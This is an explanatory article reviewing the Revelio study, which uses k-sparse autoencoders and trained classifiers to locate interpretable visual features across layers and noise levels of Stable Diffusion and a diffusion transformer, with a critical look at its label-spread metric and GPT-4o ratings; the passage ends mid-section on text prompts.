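# Revelio: interpretable visual features found in diffusion models with k-sparse autoencoders

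## What was known about the inside of diffusion models before Revelio

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image system with openly published weights, is a familiar example. The network has many layers, and each turns the image into a new set of numbers, called activations. These activations encode what the network has learned about things like dog breeds, grass and camera angles, but they aren't labelled. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) tried to find out where each kind of information is encoded. Their main tool was the k-sparse autoencoder (k-SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active units, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable thing. Vision researchers had been extracting useful activations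 from diffusion models since 2021, and language-model researchers had recently revived this kind of autoencoder.

### Training by predicting noise

To train a diffusion model, researchers take a clean image, mix random noise into it and have the network estimate the noise they added. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave an influential version of the recipe. The amount of noise depends on a timestep t, and one formula yields the noisy image directly:

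$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise of the same size, and ᾱₜ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. Each training step draws an image, a timestep between 1 and 1000 and a fresh sample of noise, then adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared error of its estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

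Generation runs in the opposite direction, from pure noise at t = 1000 to a clean image at t = 0. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image and the sampler removes part of it. The loss doesn't refer to objects or categories, so if the network represents a category such as "spaniel", it does so because that helps it estimate the noise.

Noise does not increase evenly with the timestep. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, the clean image has a weight of 0.996 in the mixture at t = 25, about 0.28 at t = 500 and less than 0.01 at t = 1000. Other models use different schedules, but the image at t = 25 is always nearly clean. Papers use "early" for both ends of the scale, so "low-noise" and "high-noise" are less ambiguous.

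### Compression, the U-Net and the diffusion transformer

Stable Diffusion works on compressed images rather than pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that nobody perceives, and that a pixel-based model has to process all of it. Training the strongest such models took 150 to 1,000 days of GPU time. The team therefore first trained an autoencoder, with an encoder that compresses the image and a decoder that restores it, and ran the whole diffusion process on the compressed version z. The loss stays the same, with z in place of x. Peebles and Xie (2022), who reused Stable Diffusion's encoder in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, report that it turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each into a grid of 32 by 32 positions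 with four numbers each, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The text prompt enters through cross-attention, which lets each position in the grid draw on the encoded words.

Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net for denoising. The first half of the network shrinks the grid that represents the image step by step, the second half enlarges it again, and skip connections carry results from the first half straight to the second. The middle layer, where the grid is smallest, is the bottleneck. Kim and colleagues call the enlarging blocks that follow it up_ft0, up_ft1 and up_ft2, in order. At up_ft1, a 512 by 512 pixel image is represented by a 32 by 32 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. They did not study the shrinking half because the skip connections pass its information to the enlarging half.

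A diffusion transformer (DiT) cuts the compressed image into patches and sends them through a stack of identical transformer blocks, 28 of them in Peebles and Xie's largest model. Every block has the same width, so a DiT has no bottleneck or enlarging path, and researchers refer to its layers by block number. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) counts DiTs and their variants among the dominant designs today.

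### Reading activations from a real photograph

The U-Net trains on noisy images, so it needs noisy input even when researchers want to study a clean photograph. They usually encode the photograph, add noise up to a chosen level t with the formula above, run the network once, and record one layer's output. They discard the network's noise estimate. Models that work directly on pixels don't need the encoding step.

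Because the added noise is random, two runs on the same photograph give slightly different activations. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, averaged the activations over several draws of noise, while Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, kept the noise fixed. Inversion, a slower alternative, runs the generation process backwards from the photograph, so each input to the network comes from one of its earlier outputs. *Diffusion Hyperfeatures* (2023), by Luo, Dunlap and colleagues, recommends inversion and warns that activations near t = 1000 can drift from the photograph and show details it does not contain.

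### What the activations turned out to hold

Baranchuk and colleagues showed early on that these activations contain information about what is in an image, which they considered far from obvious for a network that only learns to remove noise. They labelled every pixel in a few photographs by hand, using 21 classes of parts and background for horses and 34 for human faces. They then trained a small classifier to predict each pixel's class from the activations at that pixel, using one of the U-Net's 18 enlarging blocks and one timestep at a time. Such a classifier is called a probe, and if it succeeds, the layer contains information about the classes.

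The middle blocks of the enlarging half worked best at every noise level, and low-noise steps worked better than high-noise ones, which were close to useless. Baranchuk and colleagues attributed the noise effect to the picture's overall structure not having emerged yet at high noise, which leaves little to segment. Large objects became readable at higher noise than small ones. Blocks near the bottleneck worked better for large objects, and blocks near the output for small ones. A segmentation method built on five of the blocks at t = 50, 150 and 250 scored 65.0 on horses, where 100 means perfect overlap between predicted and true regions. A strong self-supervised network scored 63.4, and an earlier method based on a different kind of image generator scored 45.4. The layer comparison used only 20 training and 20 test images per dataset, and models that each generated a single kind of picture.

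Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation*, studied Stable Diffusion without using labels. They collected 20 real and generated pictures of humanoid figures and recorded activations from the enlarging half of the network at t = 540. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and displayed the top three directions as colours. In the coarsest layer, the colours mainly separated the figures from the background. In the fourth layer, legs had one colour and torsos another across all the pictures, whatever the style. Layers closer to the output showed fine detail.

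They also copied activations from one image into the generation of another, which tests cause as well as correlation. Copying the fourth layer alone did not preserve the original's structure, while copying layers 4 to 11 preserved it but also carried over colours, such as the shade of a red T-shirt. The method that worked combined the fourth layer with attention maps from other layers.

Kim and colleagues fairly criticize this analysis for using 20 humanoid images, which leaves open whether it applies to other subjects and architectures. They are less justified in grouping it with studies that analyze images one at a time, since Tumanyan and colleagues analyzed all the images together. They also attribute fine detail to the "early layers", whereas the original paper places it in the layers nearest the output. The method is also limited because three components can show that legs differ from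 torsos, but can hardly show what separates dozens of dog breeds.

The Diffusion Classifier of Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, leaves the layers alone and uses only the network's output. Given a photograph and a list of candidate prompts such as "Samoyed dog" and "Great Pyrenees dog", it adds noise to the photograph, has the network estimate that noise once under each prompt, and repeats this for many timesteps and noise samples. The prompt c with the smallest average error wins:

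$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \epsilon_i - \epsilon_\theta(x_{t_i}, t_i, c)\rVert^2$$

Bayes' rule justifies this method. The average error approximates how improbable the image is under the model given the prompt, and if all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the prompt that makes the image most probable is also the most probable prompt. In practice, the error varies far more between noise samples than between prompts, so Li and colleagues test every prompt on the same samples and compare the differences in error. The method needs no training beyond that of the diffusion model. It showed that Stable Diffusion can distinguish breeds, but it does not show which layer makes this possible.

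These studies disagreed on the best noise level. Baranchuk and colleagues favoured t = 50 to 250. The Diffusion Classifier, when limited to a single timestep, was most accurate on pet breeds near t = 500. Tang and colleagues matched points between pictures, such as the eye of one cat to the eye of another. They found that more noise and layers nearer the bottleneck gave activations closer to an object's meaning, while less noise and later layers gave finer detail. The tasks differ, so the findings may all be right. Tang and colleagues searched a grid of layers and timesteps separately for each type of matching task, and *Diffusion Hyperfeatures* avoided the choice by combining all layers and timesteps.

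### Why single units are hard to read, and how a k-SAE helps

A probe can only test for the concepts in its labels. To find what else a layer represents, one could take each number in its activations and collect the images that make it large. This tends to work poorly, and the usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents many more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, describe this hypothesis as the core assumption behind sparse autoencoders. There are more than 1,280 concepts worth representing in photographs, but any one photograph contains few of them. A network can therefore represent each concept as a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular combination of all 1,280 numbers, with some overlap between directions.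 Each number then contributes to many concepts, so it can't be interpreted as any single one.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It has many more units than the activation has numbers, and it must rebuild the activation from only a few of them. In the k-sparse version, an activation x with d numbers passes through an encoder with n units, where n is much larger than d:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\right)$$

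The matrix W_enc gives every unit a score, the two b terms are learned offsets, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the surviving units, and training minimises the error of the result:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$$

Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction. A unit and its direction make up an SAE feature (Kim and colleagues say "neuron"). A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one recognisable thing.

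A toy example has four inputs, eight units and k = 2, with all offsets set to zero. To score a unit, we multiply each number in its direction by the matching number in the activation and add the results. We assume that training has found the directions below. Each unit's name is what a person might write down after looking at the images that activate it. A picture of a dog on grass gives the activation (3.1, 1.1, 2.9, 0.9), and a picture of a cat on snow gives (3, 1, −3, −1).

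| Unit | Direction | Score, dog on grass | Score, cat on snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "dog" | (½, ½, ½, ½) | **4** | 0 |
| 2 "cat" | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 0.2 | **4** |
| 3 "grass" | (½, −½, ½, −½) | **2** | 0 |
| 4 "snow" | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 0 | **2** |
| 5 to 8 | opposites of 1 to 4 | −4, −0.2, −2, 0 | 0, −4, 0, −2 |

TopK keeps the scores in bold. For the first picture, the decoder returns 4 × "dog" + 2 × "grass" = (3, 1, 3, 1), and the loss is the sum of four squared errors of 0.1, or 0.04. The first input number is about 3 in both pictures, although they have nothing in common, so that number alone doesn't distinguish them. The eight units separate them completely. Real directions overlap in messier ways. Training rewards only a good reconstruction from few parts, so people have to inspect the parts afterwards to see whether they are recognisable.

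### From handwritten digits to GPT-4

Makhzani and Frey (2013) had earlier used the technique in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* to try to improve image classification, testing it on handwritten digits and photographs of toys. They proved that keeping the top k scores selects the right units if the directions overlap little enough. For two equally strong units, this means an overlap of at most a quarter between any two directions. They also found that units trained on digits learned small local strokes when k was large and longer strokes, closer to whole shapes, when it was smaller. When training started with a very small k, some units, which they called "dead", never became active.

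A decade later researchers used sparse autoencoders to interpret language models. Most of those built in 2023 kept few units active by penalising the sum of the unit values, a method that needs tuning and pushes all the values towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, returned to TopK, which sets the number of active units directly, and trained an autoencoder with 16 million units on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. In their tests up to 90 per cent of units stopped activating when no countermeasures were used, but countermeasures kept the share to 7 per cent in the largest model.

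When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Units could also look easier to explain than they were. One responded to the ends of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an existing automatic test gave a high score to the explanation "stop", which is far too broad. Gao and colleagues expected such errors to get worse as units become more specific. The same risk applies to pictures, since ten photographs of one breed may also share a pose or a lawn.

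By autumn 2024, the vision studies had tested layers on tasks chosen in advance or shown a few components from a few images. The autoencoder offered a way to list what a layer contains without choosing a task first. It was still unclear which layers and noise levels of a diffusion model hold which kinds of visual content across whole datasets.

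## November 2024: sparse autoencoders across layers and timesteps

Kim and colleagues ran labelled photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5, recorded the activations at several layers and noise levels, and trained a separate k-SAE on each set of activations. Most of their analysis uses Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of cat and dog photographs labelled by breed. For contrast, they also used Caltech-101, whose classes range from elephants to saxophones, and ImageNet, a much larger general dataset.

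### Building the autoencoders

Kim and colleagues ran the U-Net once per photograph with an empty text prompt. They then averaged the chosen layer's output over all grid positions to get one vector per photograph. The vector has 1,280 numbers at the bottleneck, up_ft0 and up_ft1. They do not give its length at up_ft2.

The k-SAE has 64 units for every number in the vector, or 81,920 units. Only 32 of them (0.04 per cent) may be active for any one photograph. Kim and colleagues chose k = 32 by experiment because it trained stably and kept the units sparse. After every update, they rescaled each unit's direction to length one so that the strengths of different units are comparable. Training one autoencoder took about an hour on a single GPU.

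Each autoencoder learns its own units from scratch, so unit 500 at up_ft0 has no counterpart at up_ft1. The method can compare only the general character of the features at each layer and cannot follow one feature through the network. An autoencoder trained on pet photographs learns only directions that help to rebuild them, so the choice of dataset limits what it can find, much as the choice of labels limits a probe.

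### What activates the features

The most direct way to interpret a feature is to look at the photographs that activate it most. For pets at t = 25, one bottleneck feature responds to animals on blankets and another to dogs in profile. At up_ft1, Kim and colleagues show a Persian cat feature and a Newfoundland dog feature, and eight of the nine pictures for each show the same breed. At up_ft2, one feature responds to black-and-white colouring and another to grass in the background.

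On Caltech-101 the pattern across layers seems to reverse. The bottleneck has features for sailing ships and for elephants, while up_ft1 has one for sketches and one for objects on a white background. Kim and colleagues argue that Caltech's objects have such different outlines that coarse shape is enough to separate them. Two dog breeds may have nearly the same outline, so separating them takes the finer detail available at up_ft1. This explanation is plausible and fits Baranchuk and colleagues' earlier finding that blocks near the bottleneck work better for large objects.

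These examples are a tiny share of the 81,920 units at each layer. The paper describes the units in its overview figure as random but does not explain how Kim and colleagues picked the others. In an earlier version, they acknowledged that their inspection and labelling of units by hand could be subjective, so they also needed a numerical measure.

### Label spread

Their main measure is label spread, written σ_label. They take the 1,000 most strongly activating features of an autoencoder and find the ten photographs that activate each one most. Each photograph has a class label, and they compute the standard deviation of the ten labels, then average over the 1,000 features. If y_{j,i} is the numerical code for the class of feature j's i-th photograph, and ȳ_j is the mean of its ten codes, this comes to

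$$\sigma_{label} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{j=1}^{1000}\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(y_{j,i}-\bar{y}_j\right)^2}$$

A feature whose ten photographs all show Persian cats scores zero. The autoencoder never sees the labels during training. At t = 25, Kim and colleagues report these values:

| Dataset | bottleneck | up_ft0 | up_ft1 | up_ft2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 9.48 | 9.90 | **8.59** | 9.67 |
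| Caltech-101 | **9.35** | 15.65 | 21.33 | 25.61 |
| ImageNet | **25.35** | 29.10 | 34.3 | 36.38 |

For pets, the spread is lowest at up_ft1. For the other two datasets, it is lowest at the bottleneck and rises at every later layer. Kim and colleagues conclude that up_ft1 carries the most class-specific information about breeds, while the bottleneck carries the most about general object classes. Diff-C, a classifier they trained on the same layers, is also most accurate at up_ft1 for pets, but for Caltech-101 at t = 25 it is about equally accurate at the bottleneck and up_ft1.

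### How to read a spread of 8.59

Calculating a standard deviation across breeds requires numbering them, but breeds have no natural order. *Cats and Dogs*, by Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, introduced the pet collection in 2012, with 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds. Hugging Face's *The Oxford-IIIT Pet Dataset* lists the standard codes, which run alphabetically from 0 for Abyssinian to 36 for Yorkshire terrier, with cats and dogs mixed. Kim and colleagues do not describe their numbering, so the calculations below, which are not in their paper, assume the standard codes.

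| A feature's ten photographs | Spread |
|---|---|
| 10 Abyssinians | 0 |
| 9 Abyssinians, 1 American bulldog | 0.3 |
| 9 Abyssinians, 1 Yorkshire terrier | 10.8 |
| 5 English cocker spaniels, 5 English setters | 0.5 |
| 5 American pit bull terriers, 5 Staffordshire bull terriers | 16.0 |
| 10 cats of random breeds | about 10.4 |
| 10 random photographs | about 10.0 |

The second and third rows are equally pure, with nine photographs of one breed and one of another. Their scores differ by a factor of 36 because of where the tenth photograph's breed falls in the alphabet. Averaging over 1,000 features evens out much of this variation, so the score still tends to fall as features become purer, but its scale is hard to interpret.

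Random photographs would score about 10.0, or 10.5 if Kim and colleagues used the other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by nine instead of ten. All four layers are therefore close to chance for pets, including up_ft1 at 8.59. Scores also bunch together near the top of the scale. A feature with nine photographs of one breed and one of a random other breed scores about 3.8 on average, and one with five photographs of one breed and five of random others scores about 8.7. A score of 8.59 could mean that about half of the typical feature's photographs show one breed, or equally that about 14 per cent of the features show only one breed each and the rest are random. Either way, the typical feature mixes breeds much more than the Persian cat example does.

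The lead of up_ft1 is probably not due to chance in which photographs ranked highest, since the average over 1,000 independent random features would vary by only about 0.05. However, the features are not fully independent, because many must share photographs. Kim and colleagues also report only one autoencoder per setting, so it is unclear how much retraining would change the scores.

A deeper problem is that a feature can respond to one recognisable thing that isn't a breed. A feature for cats in general scores slightly worse than random photographs, and a feature for grass may score no better, though both would be monosemantic. The high spread at up_ft2 shows that its features have little to do with breeds, but doesn't show that they are hard to interpret. Counting how many of the ten photographs belong to the most common breed would remove the dependence on the alphabet but would not solve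 this problem.

### The scores for Caltech-101 and ImageNet

Caltech-101's class numbering creates a different distortion. The loader in the machine-learning library PyTorch numbers classes by sorted folder name, with capital letters before lowercase ones. The effect of such sorting is visible in Hugging Face's *Caltech 101*, where codes 1 to 4 are two human-face classes, leopards and motorbikes, and code 6 is airplanes. Class sizes also vary widely, from about 40 to 800 images, with about 50 in most classes (Li, Andreetto and Ranzato, 2022, *Caltech 101*). Airplanes and motorbikes are the largest classes.

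Under this numbering, a feature that mixes five airplanes with five motorbikes scores 1.0, almost the same as a feature with only one class. Features that mix these large neighbouring classes could therefore account for some of the bottleneck's low score. Kim and colleagues do not break the score down by class, so we can't tell how much. Still, ten random images would score about 27 if the classes were equal in size, and somewhat more with the real sizes. The bottleneck scores 9.35, far below that level, and up_ft2 scores 25.61, close to it. The Caltech result is therefore stronger evidence of a difference between layers than the pet result, where the scores span only 1.3 points.

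ImageNet's usual numbering has 1,000 classes and keeps related ones together, with 118 dog breeds numbered consecutively. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they used all 1,000 classes, but if they did, random images would score about 270. Every layer scores below 37, so the features clearly group related images. But ten dogs of random breeds would score about 32, within the range of the reported scores. The ImageNet scores could come from features that recognise dogs in general, so they can't show that the bottleneck separates individual classes.

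### GPT-4o's rating

The published version of the paper adds ratings of features by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Using only the pet photographs, Kim and colleagues showed it the top ten for each of the 100 most strongly activating features at a layer and had it choose one of four descriptions: class-specific information, such as animals of the same breed; similar-looking animals regardless of position; foreground objects placed similarly against the background; or no detectable pattern. The table gives the percentage of each answer.

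| Answer | bottleneck | up_ft0 | up_ft1 | up_ft2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-specific | 25 | 33 | **47** | 28 |
| Similar-looking | 52 | 46 | 41 | 50 |
| Similarly placed | 22 | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| No pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rating does not depend on how the breeds are numbered, so it gives some independent support for up_ft1. With 100 features per layer, up_ft1's lead of 14 to 22 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. The differences among the other three layers are small enough to be chance. The rating is little evidence that the bottleneck specialises in placement, since 22 per cent of its features received that answer, against 20 per cent at both up_ft0 and up_ft2.

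Kim and colleagues call these percentages "accuracy", although there were no correct answers to check them against. They warn that the ratings are noisy and very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The prompt began by stating that each set of images captures some type of pattern, and almost any ten pet photographs include animals that look alike. The "no pattern" answer accounts for at most 2 per cent at every layer. Kim and colleagues did not report a control with ten random photographs, which would show how often GPT-4o reports a pattern where there is none. Also, no option clearly fits a feature that responds to grass.

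### Noise levels

To compare timesteps, Kim and colleagues kept the layer with the lowest spread for each dataset and trained new autoencoders at other noise levels.

| Dataset and layer | t = 0 | t = 25 | t = 100 | t = 200 | t = 300 | t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet, up_ft1 | 8.99 | **8.59** | 8.87 | 8.94 | 9.01 | 9.53 |
| Caltech-101, bottleneck | 11.91 | 9.35 | 8.72 | **8.17** | 10.41 | 16.65 |

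The spread for pets is lowest at t = 25, where the image is nearly clean. But it stays between 8.59 and 9.01 from t = 0 to t = 300, so without repeated training runs there is little reason to trust the exact position of the minimum. The spread rises more at t = 500, where the example features respond to texture and dim lighting instead of breeds.

Caltech-101 shows a clearer curve, with the spread lowest at t = 200 and twice as large at t = 500. Kim and colleagues suggest that moderate noise may make the activations more general, but leave the question open. One possible explanation is that moderate noise hides fine detail but leaves visible the outlines that separate most Caltech classes. The two rows differ in both layer and dataset, so they don't show whether the best noise level depends on the kind of picture, the layer or both.

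### Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the diffusion transformer

Kim and colleagues repeated the pet analysis on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later release with a different text encoder and training data. At up_ft1 and t = 25, the label spread is 9.67 for version 2.1 and 8.59 for version 1.5. They conclude that version 1.5 captures more object-specific information. Their two example features for version 2.1 respond to snowy backgrounds and grassy backgrounds. Four of the nine snow pictures show Wheaten terriers, and five of the nine grass pictures show Great Pyrenees. Snow and grass are easy to recognise, so these features may be as interpretable as the breed features of version 1.5, even though they would have a high label spread.

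For the DiT, each vector has 1,152 numbers and each autoencoder 73,728 units. Kim and colleagues tested five of its blocks at t = 25 and two image sizes:

| Image size | Block 6 | Block 10 | Block 14 | Block 18 | Block 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 pixels | 10.18 | 9.44 | **9.05** | 9.55 | 9.84 |
| 256 pixels | 10.36 | 10.16 | **10.06** | 10.11 | 10.13 |

Block 14, in the middle of the network, has the lowest spread at both sizes. At 512 pixels the curve is smooth and resembles the U-Net's, with more breed information partway through the network than near the ends. At 256 pixels all five scores are about what random photographs would produce, and they differ by only 0.3, so they provide almost no evidence for this pattern. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the trend at 256 pixels as similar, with slightly less variation between blocks.

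Kim and colleagues show one feature in block 14 that responds to Havanese dogs and another that responds to molossers, a family of heavily built dogs that includes several breeds in the collection. The molosser feature again illustrates the weakness of label spread, since five American bulldogs and five Saint Bernards would score 13.5 although both breeds are molossers. Block 6 has features for texture and light brown animals, and block 22 has one for the faces of orange cats. They found no DiT features that grouped animals by pose or composition, as the U-Net's bottleneck does. They suggest that the transformer has a weaker built-in tendency to organise information by location. However, they display only a few of the 73,728 units, so such groupings may exist among the others.

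### More units than photographs

The autoencoders are very large for the amount of data. Parkhi and colleagues collected 7,349 pet photographs, so with one vector per photograph, an autoencoder has 11 units for each photograph. If Kim and colleagues trained only on the standard training half, which has 3,680 photographs according to Hugging Face, it has 22 per photograph.

This makes memorisation possible. With more units than photographs, an autoencoder could give each photograph its own unit and rebuild all of them well without learning anything they share. Long training makes this easier. Kim and colleagues report 10 million training steps in about an hour. That is almost 2,800 updates a second, so the figure probably counts input vectors, in which case each photograph would have passed through the autoencoder more than 1,300 times. The usual test for memorisation is to apply the autoencoder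 to photographs it never saw in training, but Kim and colleagues don't report a held-out set for the autoencoders. They also don't report the reconstruction error or how many units never become active. Gao and colleagues had found that, without countermeasures, most units can go dead in this way.

The breed features suggest that the autoencoders did more than memorise, since a unit that responds strongly to eight different Newfoundlands is responding to something they share. But each photograph activates only 32 units, so 7,349 photographs produce about 235,000 activations, fewer than three per unit on average. At most 29 per cent of the units can therefore be active for ten or more photographs, and the "top ten" for every other unit must include photographs that don't activate it.

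It isn't clear whether such units affect the label spread, because Kim and colleagues do not say how they chose the 1,000 most strongly activating features. If they ranked features by their single strongest response, the list could include units that respond to only one photograph, and the other nine of their ten pictures would be arbitrary. This would push the score towards chance, and could partly explain why the pet scores are so close to it. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so an autoencoder trained on all of them would not have this problem.

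### What averaging over the image removes

At up_ft1, the vector for a photograph is the average of 1,024 positions in the grid. A ball that covers one per cent of the picture contributes only about ten of those positions, so small objects are easily lost. The average also doesn't record which position contributed what. Some information about layout survives, as the side-profile feature shows, because the activations can encode an animal's pose. But the autoencoder can't show whether the grass feature responds to the lawn itself or to something about the animals that people photograph on lawns. Telling these apart requires the separate activation at each position, which later studies used to train their autoencoders.

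## Classifiers as a check on the autoencoders, 2024 to 2025

Kim and colleagues trained a classifier, Diff-C, on the same layers. It learns from the class labels and receives the activation at every grid position, so its accuracy measures something different from label spread. If the same layers do best on both measures, the result is less likely to be an artefact of either one.

### How Diff-C works

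Diff-C has four convolutional layers, each of which computes 1,024 numbers for a grid position from the three-by-three block of positions around it. The last three also halve the height and width of the grid. Diff-C then averages over the remaining positions, and a final layer turns the 1,024 averages into one score per class. These layers have about 40 million weights. The diffusion model does not change during training.

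Kim and colleagues trained Diff-C for 30 passes over the labelled photographs, which they cropped and mirrored at random. They then measured accuracy, the percentage of photographs for which the correct class got the highest score. Besides pets and Caltech-101, they used FGVC-Aircraft, a collection of aircraft photographs labelled by model. With an empty prompt and t = 25, Kim and colleagues report these accuracies:

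| Dataset | bottleneck | up_ft0 | up_ft1 | up_ft2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 69.97 | 73.29 | **88.61** | 81.63 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 51.76 | 50.49 | **65.07** | 50.25 |
| Caltech-101 | 87.59 | 86.54 | **87.72** | 81.07 |

Random guessing among 37 breeds would score about 2.7 per cent, so every layer holds a good deal of information about breeds. Layer up_ft1 leads the next-best layer by 7 points for pets and 13 for aircraft. On Caltech-101, the first three layers are within 1.2 points of each other.

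The noise level matters much less. These are the accuracies at up_ft1:

| Dataset | t = 0 | t = 25 | t = 100 | t = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 88.28 | **88.61** | 88.29 | 86.89 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 64.09 | **65.07** | 64.15 | 63.88 |
| Caltech-101 | 86.75 | 87.72 | 87.99 | **89.22** |

Accuracy varies across noise levels by 1.7 points for pets, 1.2 for aircraft and 2.5 for Caltech-101. The gaps between the best and worst layers are 18.6, 14.8 and 6.7 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that low noise suits fine distinctions and moderate noise suits general classes. The direction of the results fits this, but t = 25 beats t = 0 on pets by only 0.33 points, or about 12 photographs if they used the standard test set of 3,669.

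In the layer table, the pets score for up_ft0 at t = 25 looks odd. It is 73.29, but at the other three noise levels up_ft0 scores between 65.87 and 67.07, below the bottleneck. Kim and colleagues also describe a dip at up_ft0 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but their figures for pets at t = 25 show a rise. Either the number is wrong or single training runs can differ by several points. The lead of up_ft1 is large enough to hold in both cases.

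### Other diffusion models

Kim and colleagues repeated the pet test on three other models. One of them, DeepFloyd-IF, works directly on pixels instead of compressed images.

| Model and layer | t = 25 | t = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck | 69.97 | 68.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, up_ft1 | **88.61** | **86.89** |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, bottleneck | 56.80 | 56.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, up_ft1 | 84.74 | 81.77 |
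| DeepFloyd-IF, bottleneck | 61.16 | 54.08 |
| DeepFloyd-IF, up_ft1 | 84.08 | 76.09 |
| DiT, block 10 | 87.49 | 80.89 |
| DiT, block 14 | **88.61** | 83.02 |

In all three U-Nets, up_ft1 is far more accurate than the bottleneck. Kim and colleagues report a gain of 13.17 points from using up_ft1 in both versions of Stable Diffusion, but that figure is the difference in accuracy between the two models' bottlenecks. The actual gains at t = 25 are 18.64 points for version 1.5 and 27.94 for version 2.1, so the reported gain is too low.

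Block 14 of the DiT ties with up_ft1 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at t = 25. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the public DiT was trained with ImageNet's class labels, many of which are dog breeds. Kim and colleagues give accuracies for only two DiT blocks, so it is unclear from these figures whether accuracy falls again after the middle of the network.

DeepFloyd-IF loses 7 to 8 points between t = 25 and t = 200, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 loses less than 2. Kim and colleagues suspect that noise does more damage when a model works on pixels. The DiT's results count against this explanation, since it works on compressed images and still loses 5.6 to 6.6 points. Different noise schedules could also explain the gap, because the same timestep can mean more noise in one model than in another.

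### Do the two methods agree?

Kim and colleagues write that their findings from the autoencoders and the classifiers "align perfectly across datasets, tasks, and model architectures". Readers can compare the two layer by layer only for pets and Caltech-101, because the paper reports no label spread for aircraft and no Diff-C accuracy for ImageNet.

For pets, both methods rank up_ft1 first but disagree about the rest. Label spread ranks the bottleneck second, followed by up_ft2 and up_ft0, while accuracy at t = 25 ranks up_ft2 second, followed by up_ft0 and the bottleneck. On Caltech-101, the bottleneck and up_ft1 are within 0.13 points of each other in accuracy, yet label spread is more than twice as high at up_ft1. Kim and colleagues note that up_ft1 has a smaller advantage on Caltech-101 than on pets, which fits their view that coarse shape is enough to separate Caltech-101's classes.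 This explains why the bottleneck does well, but not why label spread is so much higher at up_ft1 when Diff-C is about equally accurate on both.

The mismatch has several likely causes. The autoencoder receives one average per photograph, while Diff-C can use local detail, such as the shape of an ear, before it averages anything. The layers also differ in resolution. For a 512-pixel image, the bottleneck has an 8 by 8 grid and up_ft1 a 32 by 32 grid. Diff-C halves the width and height of each grid three times, which leaves one position at the bottleneck and 16 at up_ft1. Finally, Diff-C can use even faint traces of breed information, whereas label spread depends on the autoencoder's most active features. At up_ft2, those features may respond mainly to colour and grass, even though the layer contains enough information to name the breed four times out of five.

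The published numbers offer some support for the second reason. The up_ft1 layers of both Stable Diffusion versions have the same grid size as the DiT, assuming the public DiT with its two-by-two patches. Among these, higher spread goes with equal or lower accuracy:

| Layer with a 32 by 32 grid | Label spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, up_ft1 | 8.59 | 88.61 |
| DiT, block 14 | 9.05 | 88.61 |
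| DiT, block 10 | 9.44 | 87.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, up_ft1 | 9.67 | 84.74 |

The bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has almost the same label spread as DiT block 10, but its accuracy is 17.5 points lower. The methods also agree when the layer stays fixed and only the noise changes. At the bottleneck on Caltech-101, each step from t = 0 to t = 200 lowers label spread and raises accuracy, which goes from 85.83 to 88.36. These are few data points, but they suggest that label spread is more reliable for comparing noise levels, or layers of equal resolution, than for comparing layers of different sizes. A simple classifier trained on the averaged activations would have tested this directly, since it would have had the same input as the autoencoder.

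### The effect of prompts

The results so far use an empty prompt. Kim and colleagues also tried prompts that name the class, such as "a photo of a Samoyed, a type of pet". They took the class name from CLIP rather than from the true label. CLIP is a network that matches images with text and can predict an image's class without extra training.

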